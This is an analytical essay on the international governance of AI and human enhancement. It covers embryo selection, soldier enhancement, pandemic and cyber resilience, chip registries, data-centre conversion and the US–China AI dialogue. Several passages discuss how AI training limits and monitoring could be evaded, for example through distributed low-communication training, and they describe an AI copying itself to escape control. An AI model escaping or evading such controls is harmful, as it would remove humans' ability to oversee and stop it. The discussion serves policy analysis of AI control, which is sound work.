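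In *The International Governance of AI*, Faggella treats AI and enhanced minds as competing ways to gain control over what intelligence becomes. He expects both to become practical between about 2040 and 2060 and writes that "we unite or we fight". He proposes a world body that would agree on which futures to aim for and detect secret programmes, although he doubts people could ever agree on the aims.

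A race to enhance people would be separate from the AI race because it would move much more slowly. AI agents already carry out research tasks that take a skilled person days, while a child conceived next year will not finish school until the mid-2040s. If AI does most research by then, states will gain less from having slightly cleverer researchers, which is a reason not to race for them. AI's effect on enhancement matters more than enhancement's effect on AI, because very capable AI might speed up the biological research, as Greenblatt and Larsen hope it could for brain emulation.

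### Pills

Drugs are the only enhancement that armies have clearly raced to use. In the spring and early summer of 1940, the German armed forces received about 35 million methamphetamine tablets. The British learned of this, tested amphetamines themselves, and then issued millions of tablets. Germany tightened its controls on methamphetamine in 1941, after doctors reported dependence and exhaustion.

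Stimulants have given armies only a small, temporary advantage. American army researchers kept 50 volunteers awake for more than two days and found that modafinil, a newer stimulant, restored their alertness about as well as 600 milligrams of caffeine, or roughly six cups of coffee. China's military has shown off a drug called Night Eagle that is supposed to keep soldiers awake for 72 hours. The advantage does not last because rivals can learn about such drugs from medical journals and buy or copy many of them.

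The harm from these drugs falls mostly on users and the people around them. In 2002, two American pilots who had taken dextroamphetamine mistakenly bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan, killing four. The pilots' lawyers partly blamed the pills, but the air force disputed this claim.

### Brain implants

For now, brain implants restore lost abilities and add nothing to a healthy brain. In 2023 two American teams used implants to turn paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists substantial health risks among his reasons for doubting that implants will produce superintelligence. A healthy officer would have to undergo brain surgery for an implant that produces text less well than a keyboard.

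Rival states would have a fair chance of noticing progress on brain implants, since companies advertise for patients and the electrodes show up on scans. But they may still worry about each other's intentions. China's 2024 ethics guidelines on brain-computer interfaces allow some work on non-medical uses, such as regulating attention or memory, under strict supervision and if the benefit is clear.

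UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It recommends that governments protect people's brain data and freedom of thought, and advises against non-medical use on children and against employers monitoring workers' brains to measure productivity. The standard is not binding, and the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. But the standard gives lawmakers a common starting point, much as the OECD's principles did for AI, while the technology is still too weak for anyone to lose much by following the recommendations.

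### Choosing among embryos

In embryo selection, a laboratory makes several embryos by IVF, reads their DNA, and gives each a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. Because nobody edits the embryos' DNA, most laws against edited babies don't apply. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) call the service dangerously underregulated and report in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* that companies already sell it.

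Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. The expected gain depends on the number of embryos and the spread of their predicted scores. With ten embryos, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, and multiplying the two gives an expected gain of about 11.5 points over an embryo chosen at random. Turley and colleagues explain that this is the right comparison because parents who didn't select would get an average embryo. A clinic can make a weak score look impressive by comparing the best embryo with the worst instead.

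Each additional embryo adds less to the gain. Selecting from two embryos gains 4.2 IQ points and selecting from 100 gains 18.8, but going from ten to 100 increases the gain by only about 60%. The spread in predicted IQ among the embryos matters more, and it depends on how well the score predicts differences between siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, and siblings' scores vary only about 0.71 times (one over the square root of two) as much as strangers' scores. The spread is therefore 15 × 0.71 × *r*, where *r* is how many standard deviations ability rises, within a family, for each standard deviation of the score.

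*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reports the strongest result so far. The researchers tested a company's polygenic score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings and found a correlation (*r*) of 0.355 between the score and results on a test that takes a few minutes. They estimated that the correlation would be 0.456 if the test measured ability perfectly.

| Score | Spread (IQ points) | Expected gain from the best of ten |
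|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| A much weaker score | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| The 2026 score, as the short test measured it | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| The 2026 score, corrected for errors in the test | 4.8 | 7.4 |

The two 2026 figures call for caution. The company kept its method secret, and the journal's editor acknowledged that outsiders cannot verify the reported accuracy. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* reports that earlier scores explained up to 11% of the differences in cognitive ability, which would give a gain of 5.4 points if the scores worked as well within families as between them. According to an online summary of that paper, about half of their predictive power came from differences between families. If *r* is half as large within families, the gain drops to 2.7 points. Many patients also have fewer than ten usable embryos, and the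 highest-scoring one may not lead to a birth.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical blog post, estimates that choosing among ten embryos would add about 6 IQ points, less than the typical 8-point difference between one person's scores on two tests. That is a good reason for a couple not to pay for selection, but it matters less to a government, because random errors cancel out across a million children.

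Suppose a government that wants the advantage persuades a tenth of all parents to select. On the most optimistic figure, the average IQ of each year's children rises by about 0.7 points, and the first of them reach adulthood two decades later. The effect is larger at the top of the range. A selected child is more than three times as likely to score above 145, so each year's births include about a quarter more such people. That might tempt a government that cares mainly about its future physicists.

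A state that wanted to select embryos on a large scale would first have to find enough parents willing to use IVF, which accounts for less than 3% of American births. For a tenth of Chinese births to come from selected embryos, roughly 800,000 women a year would have to undergo hormone injections and an operation to collect their eggs, with a good chance of failure. China would also need its own data, because the 2026 score kept only 59% of its strength among East Asian Americans, though that estimate comes from just 136 people. Other countries could not identify a selected child, because nobody has altered the child's genome, but they would almost certainly notice hundreds of thousands of extra IVF patients.

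Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. Competition between parents is more likely than competition between governments to spread the practice. Steve Hsu, who co-founded an embryo-testing company, told an interviewer that people would want a test that made a child three times as likely to get into MIT. Parents who pay for such a test expect their own family to benefit. A president has less incentive to fund it because the children won't graduate until long after the president leaves office.

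### Editing, and the route to much larger gains

Editing could in principle do more than selection, because it can add variants that neither parent has. *Embryo Editing*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, says that editing would also improve every embryo by about the same amount, so parents would lose little if the first embryo failed to implant. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If each edit added 0.3 of an IQ point (an invented but plausible figure), an embryo would need about 25 correct edits to match the best result from selection. The teams that recently tried base editing on embryos made one change at a time and still found unintended edits. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* quotes a spokesman for an embryo-testing company as saying that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". His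 company has a commercial interest in selection, but geneticists without that interest would mostly agree.

Scientists have so far made eggs and sperm from stem cells only in mice. If they could do it in humans, the claim that states would race to enhance their people would be much more serious. A laboratory could then select an embryo, turn its cells into eggs or sperm, make new embryos from those, and select again, completing several generations in a few years. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, each of which is 15 points for IQ. If one state did this, others would have time to react before the first children grew up, but they might be reluctant to wait twenty years to see whether the method worked.

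### Soldiers

A race is most likely between armies, because they can give orders and have enemies to keep up with. France's military ethics committee published an opinion on "augmented soldiers" in December 2020. The committee ruled out genetic or eugenic practices and changes that would undermine a soldier's free will or return to civilian life, but it told the army to keep researching enhancement to avoid falling behind. The defence minister, Florence Parly, compared the policy to accepting Iron Man's armour and refusing Spider-Man's mutation, and warned that other countries would have fewer scruples.

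In a 2021 joint study, British and German defence planners urged armed forces to treat the person as a platform, a word armies normally use for ships and vehicles. They argued that governments should not leave the decision on enhancement to ethicists or public opinion, and said that potential adversaries were already developing enhancements and would not observe the same ethical limits. The study was not official policy. NATO's 2024 strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement is more restrained and commits the allies to principles of responsible use, which each must apply for itself.

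There is little public evidence that China is racing to enhance its people. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote that China had tested biological enhancement on its soldiers, but he published nothing to support the claim. A year earlier the analysts Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick had found Chinese military writers interested in gene editing, but considered its use to improve soldiers still hypothetical. In 2022 Chinese military scientists reported putting a gene from the tardigrade, a very hardy microscopic animal, into human embryonic stem cells in a dish to help the cells survive radiation.

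Some of the alarm also comes from confusing biological weapons with human enhancement. *How to Avoid a Genetic Arms Race*, by Yelena Biberman and Jonathan Moreno for The Hastings Center, quotes a Chinese military textbook on "specific ethnic genetic attacks". Both the quoted passage and the "arms race" in the title concern biological weapons, so the quotation is not proof of enhanced soldiers.

China might well have a secret enhancement programme. It could include drugs, devices and perhaps gene therapy for adults, none of which is known to give an army a decisive advantage. The larger danger is that each side will assume the other has no scruples and lower its own standards to keep up. Governments could ease this security dilemma by publishing which drugs and devices they approve for their troops.

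### What carries over from AI

Self-restraint works better for enhancement than for AI because a state that starts late loses little. If a rival began an identical version of the optimistic embryo programme above five years later, its workers, spread across 45 age groups, would be behind by an average of less than a tenth of an IQ point. A five-year delay in AI could leave a state too far behind to catch up.

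National bans also carry over from AI to human enhancement, as long as they apply to clinics and manufacturers. In *The designer baby debate could start a war*, Metzl describes how a state would have to enforce a ban against enhanced people themselves. Border officials could not recognise an edited traveller without a record of the original genome. They would have to test women for pregnancy and perhaps question them with a lie detector, and the state would have to exile or imprison people for how their parents had conceived them. He rightly calls this a police state. A government can switch off a dangerous AI model, but an enhanced child has the same rights as any other child, so the government has to enforce its ban before conception or leave the family alone.

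Supply controls are poorly suited to human enhancement. The closest equivalent to AI's chip factories is a large collection of genomes linked to test results, such as UK Biobank, which supplied most of the data for the 2026 score. Its managers can refuse access to a researcher who wants to score embryos, but they can't recall statistics that other scientists have already published. Metzl's treaty has a similar weakness. The nuclear treaty offered countries help with reactors, while his offers knowledge they can mostly read in journals.

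States have little reason to pursue a lead in human enhancement that would take twenty years to benefit them, or to threaten a rival's clinics to stop it from gaining such a lead. Partial agreements are still useful for setting common medical standards, though their members have no strong way to punish states that don't join.

Soldiers need separate protection because someone under orders can't easily refuse. Without an international agreement, a government can still guarantee them the right to say no, the removal of any implant when they leave, and medical care for later harm. Courts can help enforce these rules. In 2004 an American judge stopped the Pentagon from forcing troops to take an anthrax vaccine because the FDA had not properly approved it for inhaled anthrax. Compulsory vaccination resumed only after the agency had done so. Other countries can also learn from such lawsuits what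 an army is giving its soldiers. Chinese soldiers have no comparable way to challenge their commanders, so outsiders will learn much less about what happens to them.

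## Limiting damage and keeping a later agreement possible

A soldier's right to refuse an implant protects that soldier whatever other armies do. Governments can likewise protect hospitals, networks and laboratories against AI harms they may fail to prevent. This is called resilience, and it needs no foreign government's consent. Governments can also maintain the means to verify compliance with a treaty, in case Washington and Beijing ever want one.

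### Using the time before a capability spreads

Criminals and terrorists usually get a dangerous ability some months after the leading companies do, once an open-weight model has it. The delay helps only if defenders finish preparing in that time.

Many organisations wasted that time before the WannaCry attack of May 2017. Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows weakness used in the attack two months earlier, but they had not installed it. Wilkinson and colleagues recount that WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. A security researcher stopped it by buying a web address.

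If hospitals fix half of their remaining vulnerable computers every two months, half are still open to attack after two months and about 6% after eight. Six extra months therefore help a hospital a great deal, but only if it keeps installing fixes. A published fix also shows attackers where the weakness was, and AI can now turn that information into a working attack cheaply. Governments therefore need to pay for installing fixes quickly as well as for finding flaws, and hospitals should disconnect old equipment that nobody can update.

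Biological defences take longer. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. An international vaccine fund, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, wants to cut that to 100 days. Meeting that target would require factories and trial sites that already exist, so a government can't wait until a dangerous AI model appears to start building them.

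Disease surveillance makes those days more useful. If infections double every three days, a health service that notices an outbreak three weeks (seven doublings) sooner faces 1/128 as many cases. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the health service offered a polio booster to every child in the city aged one to nine. But a test for polio would miss a newly designed virus. To find one, laboratories would have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything that was quickly becoming more common.

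Someone who wants to build a virus will probably have to order pieces of its DNA. A careful supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences, checks who the customer is, and refuses or reports a suspicious request. Screening is still voluntary in most countries, and it often fails. With the FBI's approval, three MIT researchers, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

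Microsoft researchers found another gap when they used AI to redesign known toxins and screening software missed many of the new versions. They told the software's makers before publishing their results in October 2025, and the updated tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This made good use of the time before the capability spread. A government can go further by requiring every supplier in its market to screen orders, though a buyer could still look for a careless supplier abroad or print the DNA on a desktop machine.

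For accidents involving AI itself, Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers that take effect when an incident meets conditions set in advance. Officials could then demand data from a company, restrict a system temporarily and contact other governments. Courts would limit these powers so that nobody could use an emergency to escape democratic control. Companies would build "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, and "kill switches", which shut it down. Neither would give a developer control over open-weight copies on other people's computers.

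Resilience to human enhancement mostly means looking after the people it affects. In 2022 two Chinese bioethicists, Qiu Renzong and Lei Ruipeng, proposed a research centre to monitor and protect the health of the three children whose genomes He Jiankui had edited. Any country could plan such care for children born after treatment abroad, without approving of the clinics. DNA screening would not help find those clinics, because the materials for editing an embryo look much like those for ordinary medical research.

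### Harms that no defence covers

Better defences work mainly against attackers whose methods people can anticipate. They would do much less against a superintelligence that found weaknesses faster than anyone could repair them, or against a government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove. Vaccines and software updates also wouldn't protect a country if a rival's AI disabled its nuclear deterrent.

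An AI that could copy itself to new servers and adapt to attempts to stop it would be especially hard to contain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a RAND report on extreme responses, including shutting down the global internet or damaging electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. These measures would cut off many services people need in an emergency, and they might still fail because some data centres are shielded against a pulse.

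Resilience is therefore good protection against the first terrorist with a capable model, but not against losing control of the most capable one. To prevent that loss of control, governments would need ways to stop the training of dangerous models and to check one another's compliance.

### Counting chips and converting data centres

Marsh expects that an agreement to limit AI training would fail if either side suspected the other of hiding chips or of secretly training a forbidden model on its declared chips. He proposes a chip registry to deal with hidden chips and a plan to convert data centres so that they can run only approved models.

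A chip registry records the owner and location of every AI chip above a certain computing power. The United States could start one alone, using existing legal powers to demand records from American owners and its intelligence agencies to look for foreign data centres, which are large and give off a lot of heat. Later, China could compare the American registry with its own. Inspectors could add up the chips each factory had shipped and check that they were in the declared buildings.

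A small gap in a registry could still be dangerous. If factories have made ten million H100s and inspectors can find 98% of them, the missing 200,000 could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, running at 40% of their top speed. That is 600 times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Conversion concerns how the declared chips are used. AI companies earn most of their money from inference, which means running finished models. If switching the chips off were the only way to prove that nobody was training on them, the companies would lobby hard against any deal. Marsh wants public money to develop equipment that lets a data centre run models from an approved list but prevents it from training new ones. The government would test the equipment in small data centres, require new data centres to be quick to convert, and train a few thousand installers and auditors.

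He leaves the design to that research. One possible method is to limit how fast groups of chips can send out data, because chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they answer questions. Suppose the equipment lets each group send out only one gigabyte a second. If the groups have to exchange two terabytes after every step of training, each exchange takes 33 minutes, and 100,000 steps take more than six years. A chatbot's answers are only a few kilobytes each, so the limit would hardly affect them.

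But in 2023 Google DeepMind researchers trained small language models on groups of chips that exchanged data 500 times less often. If that worked at this scale, the exchanges would take less than five days in total, so designers would also need other safeguards, such as checking that each machine has loaded an approved model and has not changed it.

| | Chip registry | Converted data centre |
|---|---|---|
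| What a rival can check | Whether the chips made and sold match those in declared buildings | Whether the equipment is intact and only approved models are running |
| What a cheat could still do | Train on chips missing from the records | Train somewhere else, or use an approved model to design a better one |

Beijing could learn little from either tool if only Americans had examined it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chip contained tracking and remote shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied. American engineers could not expect Chinese experts to trust the equipment without letting them take it apart. Marsh suggests a first deal in which each country is open about its progress in AI and lets the other verify its large data centres. That deal would be a chance to let Chinese experts examine the equipment, and it would not limit what either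 country could build.

### How governments could lose the option

In a paper published in August, Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines whether governments that decided to restrain AI in future would still be able to do it. His standard is demanding, because they would have to be able to put a verified international limit on training. He finds 15 ways they could lose that option, in four groups.

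| What goes wrong | Examples | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| They lose track of hardware | Chips spread to hidden or uncooperative sites; more countries learn to make them | With difficulty, though they could repair a failure of monitoring |
| Limits on training stop working | Developers train across many small sites; better algorithms need less compute | With difficulty or almost never |
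| Someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model | A laboratory trains it, releases it, or lets it operate by itself | Almost never |
| Politics gets in the way | The economy depends on AI; companies lobby; states refuse inspections or go to war | Sometimes easily, sometimes with difficulty |

The third group includes models that could automate AI research, even if they are not directly dangerous. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it could take only a few, so inspectors would have to search for far smaller sites. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because a laboratory makes many copies during training and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

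Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would need only 10^24 after about four years at the slower rate, or 13 months at the faster one. A treaty would then have to lower its ceiling or allow the model. He therefore thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would also have to restrict some research, as the draft treaty does.

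Nobody knows at what point any of these changes would become irreversible, so Barnett wants governments to act before the evidence is clear. He recommends that they track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor chips, and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. He says these steps would cost relatively little now and would not commit anyone to a halt.

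That is convincing about chips, because records are much easier to keep from the start than to reconstruct later. But some of his advice has bigger drawbacks than he suggests. He would restrict small buyers' chip purchases and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies, which are easier to monitor. This would give those companies more customers and power, even though he warns that AI companies may become influential enough to block restraint. A government that followed his advice would need to protect small customers from unfair prices and arbitrary loss of access.

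Countries will probably be able to restrain heritable genome editing for much longer, because an edited gene takes generations to spread. A country could allow the births of a few children with edited genomes, then reverse its policy and still prevent nearly all later ones.

### Acting after a crisis

Governments that won't restrain AI now may want to after a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore propose drafting agreements now and keeping them until a crisis makes them politically possible. They cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to greenhouse gases used in refrigerators. An American-led draft was ready years before enough governments agreed on the aim.

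A draft agreement on AI would set out its purpose, main duties and means of enforcement, with separate modules for different emergencies. After a biological attack, for instance, governments might adopt the module on reporting threats without first agreeing on autonomous weapons. Wilkinson and colleagues also propose giving the AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis and having teams of experts from allied countries practise together. Middle powers could host negotiations.

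Governments agreed on treaties about early warning and mutual assistance only five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, and they already had the International Atomic Energy Agency as a place to negotiate. Likewise, the financial crisis of 2007–08 hurt all the large economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already existed to respond. COVID-19 killed millions but produced much weaker rules, because countries blamed one another, hoarded vaccines and disagreed about where the virus came from.

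An AI crisis could easily resemble the pandemic in this respect. If an American AI agent shut down Chinese hospitals, the Chinese government would want to know whether it was an accident, and the US government might not know either. Governments are more likely to agree after a failure that hurts them equally, has a clear cause, and falls in a field with trusted experts, but no one can ensure that the first AI disaster will meet those conditions.

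A crisis may also come too late for an agreement to help. Waiting for one makes sense only if people can survive the disaster and reverse it. If someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, a later treaty won't retrieve the copies. If a superintelligence escapes control, there may be nobody left in a position to negotiate.

Frightened governments can also write bad rules. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and officials later used it to justify collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. An AI emergency law might similarly give a president control of the strongest models without requiring the president to give it back. Wilkinson and colleagues admit that crises have not reliably produced good governance, and that poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed the financial crisis. Drafting rules in advance would partly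 help, because more people could object while there is still time to consider their objections. Any emergency powers should also expire unless a parliament renews them.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two great powers have begun to set up a channel for such emergencies. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the countries should work together to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI".

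Xi's state visit in September produced more definite terms. The official American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), it sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence), with the next exchange due by November. It also promises a channel for communicating about incidents but does not define "incident".

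China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official Chinese account, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The eight items include "an artificial intelligence dialogue", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese state media supplement carried by the Los Angeles Times. So the two sides described their new forum in different terms, although the White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence".

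China and the United States also seem to want different things from dialogue. China's spokesman had spoken of improving governance, but Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." The two countries can still exchange warnings despite that disagreement, because neither has to accept the other's rules to do so.

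Berkowitz reports that some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it is unclear which incidents would prompt a call or what each side would disclose. Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA suggested different thresholds for a call. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might be enough. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and said anything affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

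A low threshold for sending messages gives more warning but reveals more about each country's laboratories, and officials may stop reading the messages if most are trivial. Countries can keep more secrets with a high threshold, but the first message may arrive after the damage is done. The two countries could use both thresholds, with technical staff exchanging routine reports and leaders speaking only about the most serious cases. Triolo says each side would need dedicated staff, and that whether the channel survives tense periods would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

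Neither government can report an incident that its companies have concealed. Triolo therefore thinks both countries first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents. California already requires this and New York will from January, but those reports go to state officials. OpenAI's failure to tell the European Commission about a May incident shows that companies may not report incidents even when the law requires it.

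A government may also choose not to use the channel. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station. A runaway AI might leave no trace that other countries could detect. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular tests and low-level exchanges would make silence easier to notice and a first call less awkward.

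On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected the governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Nine days later in Shenzhen, Xi repeated that AI should stay under human control, according to a Xinhua report carried by Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had said the same at the White House in September, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*.

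The main new result was the promise on military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Limiting the promise to "major" actions could still allow many autonomous drone operations and cyberattacks. Neither government seems to have announced that the incident channel is open or published a threshold for using it.

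Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought September's results might already be close to the most that relations could support. A working channel would still be worth having, but at the moment it relies heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump as telling Xi that while they were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem." Their fourth meeting of the year, expected in Miami in December, would be a good time to name the officials who will run the channel after both have left office.

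### When a better fallback makes a deal harder

A party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA, is what it can expect if talks fail. A stronger American BATNA might persuade China to make concessions, but it might also persuade Washington that it doesn't need a deal. Marsh worries about both effects. A stronger American position could help if the United States wants an agreement and China is delaying, but if both countries are already close to wanting one, making a race less frightening could remove their reason to sign.

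Suppose a race that ends safely is worth 10 units in total, of which the United States expects 6 and China 4. If it ends in catastrophe, both get nothing. A deal avoids the catastrophe but loses 1 unit to inspections and delay, which leaves 9 to divide. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 4.8 to the United States and 3.2 to China. The United States will accept any deal that gives it at least 4.8, and China needs at least 3.2, which leaves up to 5.8 for the United States. The bargaining range is therefore any split that gives the United States between 4.8 and 5.8.

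| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Least the United States accepts | Most China will leave it | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 5% | 5.7 | 5.2 | None |

As racing looks safer, the range of deals both governments would accept shrinks, and below a 10% risk of catastrophe no deal satisfies both. If they put the risk at 5%, they expect racing to be worth 9.5 units to them combined and a deal only 9, so by their own accounting they are right to race. But the rest of the world shares the catastrophe and gets no part of the prize. And if the true risk is 20%, racing is worth only 8, so they have turned down a better deal because they underestimated the risk.

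A larger American lead instead makes every possible deal worse for China, without narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. Suppose the lead raises the American share of a safe race from 6 to 8 and cuts China's from 4 to 2, while the risk stays at 20%. The United States now insists on at least 6.4, and China will concede up to 7.4. In theory, China should still accept a deal to avoid the race.

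A treaty may have to set equal limits, because neither government could easily defend unequal ones at home. If each side gets 4.5, the United States prefers the deal to racing only when it thinks the risk is at least 25%. With the larger lead, that threshold rises to 44%. China would accept equal terms in both cases, so here a stronger American fallback only makes the United States less likely to agree.

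The BATNA problem matters much less in human enhancement, where states can manage without an agreement and have less to gain from one. For AI, the problem is a reason to be careful with measures that make racing more attractive, such as laws that let the US government combine American companies' compute, or preparations to sabotage Chinese data centres. Marsh lists both and fears they would also increase the risk of escalation.

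Better hospitals and DNA screening do not have this drawback, because they protect people from terrorists and accidents without making a race to superintelligence much safer. The registry and the conversion equipment are better still because they lower the cost of a deal. If they cut it from 1 unit to 0.5, a 10% risk leaves a bargaining range of 0.5 where there was none. Washington could begin this work without giving up any of its lead, and publish the designs so that Beijing could start looking for faults.
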